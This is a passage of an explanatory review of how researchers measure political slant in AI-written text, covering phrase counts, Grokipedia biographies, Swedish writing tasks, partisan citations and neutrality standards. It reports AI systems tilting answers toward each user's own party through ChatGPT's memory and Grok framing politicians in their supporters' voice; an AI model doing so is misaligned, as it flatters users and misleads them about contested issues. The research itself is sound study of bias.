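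Topics are harder to separate from slant. The most Democratic phrases of 2005 included "Rosa Parks", the civil rights activist, who died that year, and the most Republican ones included "Grand Ole Opry", the country music show. Neither phrase expresses a political position. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to exclude the Chicago Defender, a historically Black newspaper, because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. Much of that gap came from the phrase "African American", which Democrats in Congress used more often than Republicans but a Black newspaper would use whatever its politics.

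Counting phrases can even place an argument on the wrong political side. The invented sentence "The minimum wage destroys jobs for poor people" is a conservative argument, but it contains two of the most Democratic phrases on the list, "minimum wage" and "poor people".

The choice of topic can be a form of slant. A newspaper that reports every Democratic scandal and ignores the Republican ones favours the Republicans, even if its wording is neutral. Measures of newspaper slant can therefore reasonably count topics, because editors decide what to cover. But a chatbot's user usually chooses the topic, so a fair test should compare the chatbot's text with human writing on the same topic.

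The greatest weakness of phrase counts is that they miss omissions. A report that lists only the months in which employment rose may contain no partisan phrases. Groseclose and Milyo believe that for every false statement in the news, there are hundreds or thousands of cases in which a journalist selects true facts that only one side would mention. In one of their examples, the New York Times reported in 2002 that the tax authorities were auditing more of the working poor and fewer people with high incomes. In another, the Washington Times reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses, but did not mention that this was a tiny part of the federal budget.

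Phrase counts can roughly indicate what newspapers omit if reporters who prefer one party's words also tend to prefer its facts. That connection may not hold for a language model. Developers can train a model to avoid loaded terms without changing which facts it selects. Its articles would then score near the middle while omitting the same facts as before.

Measuring omissions directly requires a list of the facts a text could have included, which Groseclose and Milyo consider nearly impossible to compile for most news stories. The list is easier to compile when the facts come from a fixed set of figures. Groseclose and Milyo describe a study by Lott and Hassett of newspaper headlines about official economic statistics. After accounting for the figures, the study found that nine of ten major newspapers were more likely to print a negative headline when the president was a Republican. Researchers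 could test a language model similarly, by giving it identical employment figures under a Democratic and a Republican president and comparing which months it mentions.

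## How far machine-written text leans

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) applied the congressional-phrase method to 20 conversational language models and found that all 20 wrote more like Democrats than like Republicans. Those models are several generations old. Studies from 2026 have found leans in both directions, and one of them, a large study from Sweden, found no clear preference for any party.

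### Partisan phrases in chatbot answers

Rozado chose two-word phrases much as Gentzkow and Shapiro had, but from congressional speeches made between 2010 and 2022. Democrats favour 1,000 of the phrases, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and Republicans favour another 1,000, such as "illegal immigrants" and "government spending". Each model then wrote 5,160 texts: 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short commentaries on each of 290 public figures.

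Rozado then measured how far each model's use of the 2,000 phrases was from each party's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are a phrase's shares in two bodies of text, and the sums run over all the phrases. The divergence is 0 if the two texts use the phrases in identical proportions and 1 if they have no phrases in common. A model's score is the difference between two divergences:

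score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

A negative score means the model is closer to the Democrats. Suppose there are only two phrases, which Democrats use in an 80/20 split, Republicans in a 20/80 split, and a chatbot in a 60/40 split. The chatbot's divergence is 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans, so it scores −0.09.

To check the method, Rozado scored a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. He compared the results with ratings by AllSides, which classifies outlets from left to right. The correlation was 0.80, so the phrases distinguish left-leaning outlets from right-leaning ones well. But the correlation would be the same if every outlet's score moved the same distance towards the Democrats, so it doesn't show that a model scoring below zero is on the Democratic side.

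Rozado gives a reason to doubt that a score of zero is neutral. Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget" and "fiscal year". Ordinary prose would then score as Democratic whatever its author's politics. He also tested two models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, whose training data was deliberately skewed. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightwingGPT leaned only slightly the other way. LeftwingGPT may have been the more extreme of the two, or the scale may make even right-wing prose look less Republican than it is. Rozado leaves the question open because it is hard to establish what everyday English looks like.

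The prompts may also have supplied some of the phrases. "Voting rights" was one of the topics and is also a phrase that Democrats favour, so repeating the question would have moved a model's text towards the Democrats. Other topics, such as Second Amendment rights, may have had the opposite effect. One prompt was a request for ways the United States could refine its policies on a topic. That encourages proposals for new programmes, which suit the vocabulary of people who want the government to do more.

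Three other tests in the same study, which didn't count phrases, also found a left lean. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified most of the policy recommendations as left-leaning and found the commentaries more positive about left-of-centre figures than right-of-centre ones. The models also scored left of centre, on average, on three political questionnaires. Everyday English cannot explain these results, so the chatbots of that period probably did lean left by American standards. The size of the lean is harder to know, because two of the three tests relied on GPT-4o-mini to judge where the centre was.

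The lean was milder in six base models, which are trained only to predict text. Post-training may therefore have strengthened an existing lean. But base models often write incoherently, which would make any lean harder to detect.

### Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians

Machine-written text can also lean further right than its human-written equivalent. In October 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, and presented it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so any slant can reach people who never visit the site.

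Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to members of the current Congress. They collected 1,162 pairs in February 2026 and the full set on 8 November, five days after the midterm elections. Both biographies in a pair describe the same person, so differences between them can't come from the choice of subject, but they can come from which parts of a career each biography covers.

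One pair of sentences concerns Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio. Wikipedia reports that in April 2019 he signed a bill prohibiting abortion once a fetal heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia reports the same but begins the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate" and adds that the limit typically falls at around six weeks of pregnancy. Koch and Posztos used Political DEBATE, a program that classifies political text, to estimate the probability that each sentence's author supported conservatives. The estimate was 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. The law's critics tend to stress the six-week detail, so the classifier was probably responding to the opening words.

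Koch and Posztos scored every sentence of at least five words in this way and averaged the results:

lean = average of [P(author supports conservatives) − P(author supports liberals)]

In February, Grokipedia's version leaned further right than Wikipedia's in 89% of the 572 Republican biographies, and the average shift was 0.126. DeWine's biography was typical, with its score rising from 0.056 to 0.182. Among the 590 Democratic biographies, 53% leaned further right, and the average shift was 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across 98,013 biographies of people of all kinds, the average shift was only 0.002. The shift therefore appears when Grok writes about Republicans, and its general style does not read as conservative.

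Grokipedia's biographies of Democrats scored about 0.04 higher than Wikipedia's both for supporting conservatives and for supporting liberals, so the two changes cancelled out. In the biographies of Republicans, the conservative score rose by 0.129 and the liberal score by only 0.002.

The Democratic average also combines politicians who moved in opposite directions. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos used DW-NOMINATE, a score based on votes in Congress that runs from negative for liberals to positive for conservatives. Each additional point raised a biography's lean by 0.210 on Wikipedia and by 0.437 on Grokipedia, which is 2.08 times as much. The difference between the encyclopedias follows a straight line:

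shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

| Politician's ideology score | Predicted shift |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (strongly liberal) | −0.05 (to the left) |
| −0.3 | 0.00 |
| 0 | +0.07 (to the right) |
| 0.5 (strongly conservative) | +0.18 (to the right) |

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party, but their equation also includes a shift to the right. A politician at 0.5 moves right nearly four times as far as one at −0.5 moves left, and a politician at zero also moves right. This shift is relative to Wikipedia, whose articles Greenstein and Zhu found more Democratic than Britannica's, so part of it could be a correction. The stretch is harder to defend as a correction, because it makes the most liberal politicians' biographies even more left-leaning than they are on Wikipedia.

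The pattern was almost unchanged in November, although xAI had apparently rewritten part of Grokipedia in March. The slope was also about twice as steep among members of the current Congress, and within each party separately.

Musk's campaign spending doesn't seem to explain it. His America PAC, a fund that pays for election campaigning, spent at least $100,000 on the races of 27 Republicans in the sample. Their biographies shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. With so few politicians, the test could have missed a small extra shift, but it rules out one of more than about 0.07.

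### Describing a view or sharing it

The main weakness of the comparison is that the classifier can't distinguish describing a position from endorsing it. Wikipedia's biographies of conservatives, for example, also score as more conservative, presumably because they describe conservative views and not because their volunteer editors hold them.

Suppose a senator's Wikipedia biography has 100 sentences, 10 of which describe conservative positions, and the classifier gives those 10 a conservative probability of 1 and the rest 0. The biography's lean is then 0.10. If 20 of 100 sentences in Grokipedia's biography describe such positions, its lean is 0.20, even if neither author takes a side. Grokipedia could therefore double the slope just by giving political positions twice the share of each biography. Koch and Posztos found a similar ratio in the third of article pairs closest in length, but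 articles of equal length can still divide their space differently.

They also counted phrases typical of Republicans in Congress, a check that needs no language model. These phrases were significantly more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but not in its biographies of Democrats, so the result is not just a fault in the classifier. But the count doesn't distinguish describing Republican positions from endorsing them, because a longer description would naturally contain more of these phrases.

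The DeWine sentence is better evidence that Grokipedia's framing differs, since both versions report the same act. Even there, "pro-life advocate" is an accurate description of DeWine, though it uses the movement's own name for itself. People would have to read a sample of sentences from both encyclopedias and judge each one to find out how much of the overall shift is endorsement.

### Other audits of Grokipedia

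Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked instead whether each article was biased for or against its subject. They used 1,394 pairs of articles about people who had served in governments around the world. Four language models, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to 2 (strongly biased in favour). The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased, more often for the politician than against.

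All four models rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, including Grok, which wrote it. Grok rated 66% of Grokipedia's articles and 70% of Wikipedia's as neutral, the smallest gap of the four. The direction of this difference is more reliable than the percentages. Claude rated only 25% of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%, so a different panel of models could have produced a very different share of biased articles. Vlahos and colleagues have not yet compared the ratings with those of human readers.

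The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's own rules do, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs, 86% stayed exactly the same, so the definition probably had little effect.

Grokipedia and Wikipedia favoured different politicians. Vlahos and colleagues matched each politician with experts' assessments of their party. On Grokipedia, politicians from economically right-wing parties received more favourable articles, by 0.22 points for each standard deviation to the right. Politicians from parties more supportive of LGBT equality received less favourable articles on Grokipedia (−0.10) and more favourable ones on Wikipedia (+0.08). Politicians from parties committed to free elections and political pluralism also received more favourable articles on Grokipedia, which doesn't fit a simple left–right division.

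Koch and Posztos suggest that the spectrum is stretched because Grok writes about each politician in the voice of their supporters. That would produce flattering biographies of both left-wing and right-wing politicians, but Vlahos and colleagues found this pattern only on the right. The two findings may be compatible if some articles dwell on a liberal's positions in order to criticise them. Koch and Posztos's classifier might score such an article as left-leaning, while a judge of favourability would score it as hostile. The difference could also come from the samples, since one study covers American politicians and the other covers ministers from many countries.

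Vlahos and colleagues describe a smaller study by Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, who used a classifier to score six pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on controversial topics. Both encyclopedias mostly framed their subjects in a left-leaning way, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. Six pairs are too few to establish a general pattern, but they illustrate that a text can be to the right of Wikipedia without being right-wing.

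Grokipedia took much of its content from Wikipedia and changed it unevenly. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026), by Hadad, Loru and colleagues, examines the introductions of 395 pairs of articles from the two sites. On pages about American politics, Grokipedia generally had more praise and less about controversies than Wikipedia. The researchers describe this as local reframing of particular people within a structure inherited from Wikipedia.

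Triedman and Mantzarlis found in *What did Elon change?* (2025) that Grokipedia's first version was longer than Wikipedia and cited many more sources, of very mixed quality, including some conversations with the Grok chatbot. These differences were largest in articles on elected officials and controversial topics. Grokipedia has since changed a great deal. In Vlahos and colleagues' sample, average article length fell from about 15,500 words to 6,500 between the first version and the next, so the early findings may no longer hold to the same extent.

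### Taking sides on Swedish policy

A text can also lean by taking a side on an issue without mentioning a politician. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues measured this before Sweden's September 2026 election in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) by asking six models to write essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts in Swedish. They chose writing tasks because voters more often ask a chatbot to do something than to state its own position.

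The researchers combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from Swedish voting guides, with 77 writing tasks. Each request had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. This produced 148,302 responses. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each response as entirely or mostly for the proposal, balanced, entirely or mostly against it, or a refusal. The researchers plan to have people check 540 of these classifications but have not finished.

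When the request was neutral, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT mostly wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok 4.3 mostly wrote one-sided texts supporting the proposal on 50, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so on 38. No model mostly wrote opposing texts on any proposal.

Since the list contains both left-wing and right-wing proposals, much of this support probably reflects a tendency to agree rather than an ideology. The wording of the requests may have encouraged that tendency. The paper's example of a neutral request, for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", already specifies which side to argue. Bruinsma and colleagues therefore warn against reading support for the proposals as a political position.

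Comparing the models with one another gets round part of this problem, because they all received the same requests. The researchers scored each text from −2 (entirely against) to 2 (entirely for) and averaged the scores for each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, while Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender:

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five |
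|---|---|---|
| Make health and education staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |

Of the last two proposals, repealing the act is a conservative demand and a third legal gender is a liberal one, but the other five models on average supported both. Grok supported repeal more strongly than they did and opposed a third legal gender, a pattern that agreeableness cannot explain.

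Bruinsma and colleagues also calculated each model's average distance from each of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, though for Grok they were practically tied with the centre-right Moderates. Once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

The distance measure can make a neutral model look partisan. Each party's position on a proposal is −2, −1, 1 or 2, but a model whose texts were all perfectly balanced would score zero on every proposal. It would be one point from a party that somewhat agreed or disagreed and two points from a party that strongly agreed or disagreed, so it would seem closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers. This matters most for the OpenAI model, whose texts were usually balanced.

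### Partisan websites as sources

Chatbots that search the web can pick up a slant from what they find. In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published an audit in Politico Magazine about "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local news. The analysts chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes the audit at length.

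The chatbots cited at least one of these sites in 48.2% of the 168 answers. The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, but each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so a single answer changes its rate by about four points. In 7.7% of answers, such sites were the only sources cited in the body of the answer, although the list at the end included other sources. Only one answer identified a source as partisan.

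The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts say the progressive sites published far more often, which may explain the gap without any political preference in the chatbots. They also built the questions around the sites' own coverage, so the chatbots probably cite these sites less often when answering ordinary election questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) notes that NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

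The audit counted citations and didn't measure how far the answers leaned. A chatbot could cite a partisan site for a candidate's date of birth, or cite one and then contradict it. But a source can affect an answer, as an example from the broadcaster NPR shows. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the most detailed published plan, and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

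In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that the Beacon belonged to a network of sites that promoted Democratic candidates. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in NPR's test, while Google's products did not promote the sites.

When asked different questions, chatbots cited a source from the political right. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited a site called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot did so in 75%. One man, whom Werdmuller describes as right-wing, built the site with AI to influence chatbots' answers. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit organisations, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of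 tests. The slant chatbots pick up from online sources can therefore change within weeks, without any change to the model, as people publish new material.

### One question from different users

A chatbot may also give different answers to people with different politics. ChatGPT's memory feature can draw on a user's earlier conversations. Most audits don't measure its effect because they use a programming interface with no user history.

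*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports an audit by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension used the participants' own accounts to ask ChatGPT about the candidates, the administration, local election news and how to vote. It sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to 3 (favouring the Republican side), with no indication of which ones drew on memory.

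The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT words its answers differently each time. For example, if two answers without memory differ by 0.8 points on average, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.9, only the extra 0.1 can be due to memory. The actual excess was also roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, or 0.12 standard deviations. With memory on, answers also moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average.

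This effect is too small to detect by reading a single answer. The evidence that answers moved towards the user's side is weaker than the evidence that they changed at all, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. But the comparison could understate personalisation, because a model can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

An audit can easily miss a lean towards each user's own side. If answers to Democrats move left and answers to Republicans move right by the same amount, the average over all users does not change. Users would also have trouble noticing the lean. The students in Vallone and colleagues' study saw even-looking coverage as hostile to their side, so partisans may well accept a slight tilt in their own favour as fair.

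The tilt seems to come from what answers emphasise. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. An earlier version of their post, quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), reported that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. However, McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates, so Princeton's low figure for ChatGPT may not apply to every chatbot or every way of asking.

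### Model, country and task

A lean measured once is a poor guide to a model's other work, as Grok's results show. When Rozado combined his four tests, an early version of Grok was the second least biased of the 20 chatbots but still leaned moderately left. Grok 4.3's Swedish texts were more conservative than its rivals' on migration and crime, and Grokipedia's biographies lean further right than Wikipedia's for Republicans but further left for the most liberal politicians. xAI may have changed Grok's politics between versions, or the tasks may bring out different leans. To find out, researchers could give several current models the same source material and ask each to write the same biographies. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that it is unknown whether other models' biographies would also lean further in both directions than Wikipedia's.

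The country matters because researchers compare a text with that country's parties. Bruinsma and colleagues took their writing tasks from IssueBench, an American study that found every model it tested closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Their own results for Sweden were less clear, which they suggest is because Sweden is generally further left than the United States. Support for generous public welfare might make an essay sound like a Democrat's in the United States, but it would do little to distinguish Sweden's main parties. The number of parties may also matter. With eight parties instead of two, some will have similar positions, and it takes more evidence to show that a model is closer to one of them than to its neighbours.

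The task can change the result within one country. In *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024), researchers had a chatbot score parties for the 2024 European elections. As recommendations to Swedish voters, the Social Democrats scored 7.33 on average and the nationalist Sweden Democrats 2.89. The gaps between those parties were much smaller in the texts that Bruinsma and colleagues collected two years later. The models had changed by then, but the task was also different, since scoring a party requires a verdict on it and writing an essay on fuel tax does not.

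A user's instructions can outweigh all these differences. When Bruinsma and colleagues asked for texts that called a proposal a bad idea, at least 97% of each model's responses, on average, argued against it. That includes the OpenAI model, whose responses were usually balanced when the request was neutral. A reader who hasn't seen the prompt cannot tell whether a text's slant came from the model or the user.

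## Which standard of neutrality, and what readers see when they compare

Anybody who calls a text slanted is comparing it with some idea of a neutral text, and people have different ideas. Five standards are common among researchers and AI companies:

- The midpoint: a neutral text stands halfway between the main parties. Rozado's phrase scale, for example, has its zero at an equal distance from Democratic and Republican speech.
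- Equal treatment: a neutral program helps equally well with mirrored requests, such as an essay for a carbon tax and an essay against one.
- Equal approval: a neutral text wins as much approval as it can from people on opposing sides, and wins it equally.
- Fidelity to evidence: a neutral text states what the evidence supports, whichever party that helps.
- Declining to take a position: a neutral program gives no verdict of its own, though it may still provide information.

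### A mistaken party and a moral dispute

Suppose one party in a country believes violent crime has doubled in ten years, while the other believes it has fallen by 20%. Police records and victim surveys both show a 20% fall. Someone asks a chatbot what has happened to crime.

The midpoint between a 100% rise in crime and a 20% fall is a 40% rise, so that answer is false. Taking the midpoint also rewards exaggeration, because if the mistaken party starts claiming that crime has tripled, the midpoint moves to a 90% rise.

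Equal treatment fails in a different way, because a chatbot can write equally strong essays for the two claims only if it invents evidence for one or withholds evidence for the other. Equal approval may favour vague answers. "Crime fell" might please 80% of one party's supporters and 40% of the other's, while "the figures are disputed" might please 55% of each. If the chatbot declines to take a position, everyone keeps their original belief, which suits the party that is wrong. Of these standards, only fidelity to evidence gives the person a correct answer.

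Following the evidence helps much less with the question of whether abortion should be legal. Evidence can establish how many abortions take place and how a ban changes that number, but not how to weigh the moral status of a fetus against a woman's control over her body. The midpoint, perhaps a limit at some week of pregnancy, is itself a position that many people on both sides reject, and it would differ between countries. Equal treatment works well here because a chatbot can write a good essay for each side without inventing anything, but it doesn't determine what the chatbot should write when somebody just asks whether abortion should be legal.

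A chatbot can avoid taking a position by setting out each side's best arguments, which might also earn similar approval from both sides. Refusing to answer is cruder, and it would fail a woman who only wants to know what the law in her state allows.

Many political questions combine the two kinds. A chatbot could report the evidence on what a ban does and describe the disagreement about whether a ban is right, but it has to tell the two parts apart. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political economist Andrew Hall gives an example of a chatbot failing to do this. In February 2024, somebody asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide.

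Hall also describes how a balance rule can discourage people from covering a subject at all. From 1949 to 1987 the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Many people believe that broadcasters avoided controversy because each contentious programme obliged them to give opponents airtime.

### Whether full neutrality is possible

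Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that nobody can build a fully neutral system, meaning one that doesn't favour some political viewpoints over others. Their case is partly philosophical. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it already favours some views. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political positions too. Inaction favours whichever side is stronger. Nobody could verify that an action was neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

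They add two technical reasons: the people who write and select training data have views of their own, and language models vary their answers, so a model that was neutral on average could still give slanted answers to particular users.

Fisher and colleagues nevertheless want developers to aim for neutrality. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. For a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label its bias. A company can have its system give everyone similar answers or match each user's politics, or it can publish a description of the system's bias. Society can also rely on multiple models with different leanings.

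Fisher and colleagues rate all eight approaches for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control, and none does well on all five. Refusals are fair and easy to understand but often frustrate people. Presenting every reasonable view is fair and informative, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, the answers become long, and weak positions may gain undeserved credibility.

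One objection is that if there is no neutral point to approximate, it is unclear why a model that presents both sides is closer to neutral than one that argues for a single side. The list also contains opposing standards. For example, Princeton's audit found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers very slightly towards the user's party, which is a small failure if neutrality means giving everyone similar answers but a success if it means matching each user.

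Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, avoid this problem by asking what neutrality is for. Their answer, borrowed from the study of conflict mediation, is that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides. Researchers can measure trust, and readers on both sides may trust a text even if its author's ideals are not value-free. Similarly, a referee can be neutral between two teams while enforcing rules that reflect somebody's view of how football should be played.

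This is a good reply as long as both teams accept the rules, but some partisans don't. One of Stray and colleagues' participants disliked a balanced answer about school vouchers because they thought the opposing side was wrong and there was nothing to balance. Fisher and colleagues are right that no text can be neutral between such a person and someone who wants to hear both sides. But their argument doesn't show that neutrality is impossible among the many people who do want to hear both.

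### Judging anonymous answers in pairs

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall let readers decide what was slanted. They put 30 contentious political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed Americans different models' answers to the same question and asked them to judge the slant. Participants knew that AI had written the answers but not which model, so their opinions of Musk or OpenAI couldn't directly affect their ratings.

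In Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people gave 180,126 evaluations, and both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as biased towards Democratic views. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. Musk's xAI had the second-highest perceived slant.

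The researchers repeated the test in late summer 2025. This time, Hall writes, participants rated Grok as the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model they did not see as noticeably left of centre. Republicans saw the largest lean, but Democrats also saw a left lean in three of the five main models.

The Democrats' ratings are the most informative. The hostile media effect would lead committed Democrats to see balanced answers as leaning right, so when they report a left lean, it is unlikely to be just a partisan complaint. The size of the lean is harder to determine. Participants judged slant against their own idea of the centre, and they saw answers in pairs, so a mildly left-leaning answer may have looked neutral next to a strongly left-leaning one. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than their distance from zero.

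Participants objected, for example, to an answer they saw as left-leaning. In it, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the United States should abolish the death penalty because executions leave no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility that executions deter murder. A reader who saw only this answer might have noticed its position without noticing that these arguments were missing.

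When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall instructed models to be neutral, participants, especially Republicans, saw less of a left lean in the answers. They also rated the answers as higher in quality and said they were more likely to use the model. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". A Google model's answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that the states remain divided.

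It is unclear whether the added arguments or the cautious words made the difference. If readers mainly responded to the words, a developer could make a model seem more neutral without making its content more balanced. The researchers could test this by adding only cautious words to some answers and only the missing arguments to others. Hall also told Harrison that a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo. An answer that only notes disagreement about the death penalty gives readers no reason to change the law, whatever the law is.

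The researchers warn that readers can see a correct statement as biased or an incorrect one as neutral. They don't think this explains their results, because they chose questions that depend mostly on values. But it would matter if companies used such ratings more widely. In the crime example, the mistaken party's supporters would probably call the correct answer slanted, and a company that trained its model to avoid such complaints would make it less accurate. Hall and his colleagues plan to test how people react to questions with clear factual answers.

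### Equal approval from opposing sides

Stray and colleagues developed equal approval into a precise definition and tested it in a study published in May 2026. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that an answer receives from the two sides of an issue. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. The most neutral answer is then:

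the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

The frontier matters because an answer can be equally unpopular with everyone. A refusal might score 0.3 with both sides, but an answer that scored 0.6 with one side and 0.65 with the other would be better for both.

The researchers chose 20 disputes about American policy and collected ten questions about each from Reddit, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered every question without special instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. A total of 7,434 Americans gave their position on four issues and read one anonymous answer about each. They rated each answer on seven statements, producing 208,152 ratings.

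The main statement was "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 for strong disagreement to 1 for strong agreement. The averages across all 20 issues were:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
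| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives, and GPT-5.4 had the largest gap. Grok's ordinary answers had almost no gap, but both sides liked them less than the balanced answers, so they were not the most neutral by this definition.

Grok also leaned in both directions depending on the issue, which its average doesn't show. For example, liberals preferred its answers on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives preferred its answers on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Most of the models did better with conservatives on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech.

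The balanced answers came closest to the definition on 12 of the 20 issues. Every issue had at least one type of answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The averages across all issues are fairly precise, but the results for particular issues are less certain, because each type of answer had only about 186 readers per issue and the best of eight noisy scores tends to look slightly better than it really is.

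When people read a balanced answer instead of one that argued for their side, their approval fell by only about 0.06 on average, on both sides. The major exception was abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to seeing the other side's case at all. A developer that tried to equalise approval on abortion might have to weaken one side's arguments, which would make the answer less fair by most other standards.

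These results also complicate Hall's conclusion that people want neutral answers rather than an echo of their own views. In his study, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that participants had judged unslanted. But participants may have judged a one-sided answer unslanted because they agreed with it. Stray and colleagues decided in advance which side each answer would take, and found that people approved most of answers that took their own side, rather than neutral ones, though the preference was small.

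Politically charged questions significantly lowered approval, especially of the models' ordinary answers, possibly because a model that repeats a loaded premise or rebukes the user for it annoys one side. Tests that use only neutral questions may therefore overstate how well models do in heated conversations.

Both sides can approve of an answer that is false, and Stray and colleagues deliberately chose disputes about values. They expect their standard to encourage accuracy on factual questions too, because each side would object to the other's misleading arguments, but they haven't tested this. In the crime example, the standard would encourage accuracy only if the mistaken party's supporters accepted the records when they saw them, and some would probably reject them.

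### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their models

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests for equal treatment. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposing political perspectives, and the tasks range from persuasive essays to funny stories. A Claude model judges whether the two responses are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. It separately records refusals and whether responses acknowledge opposing views.

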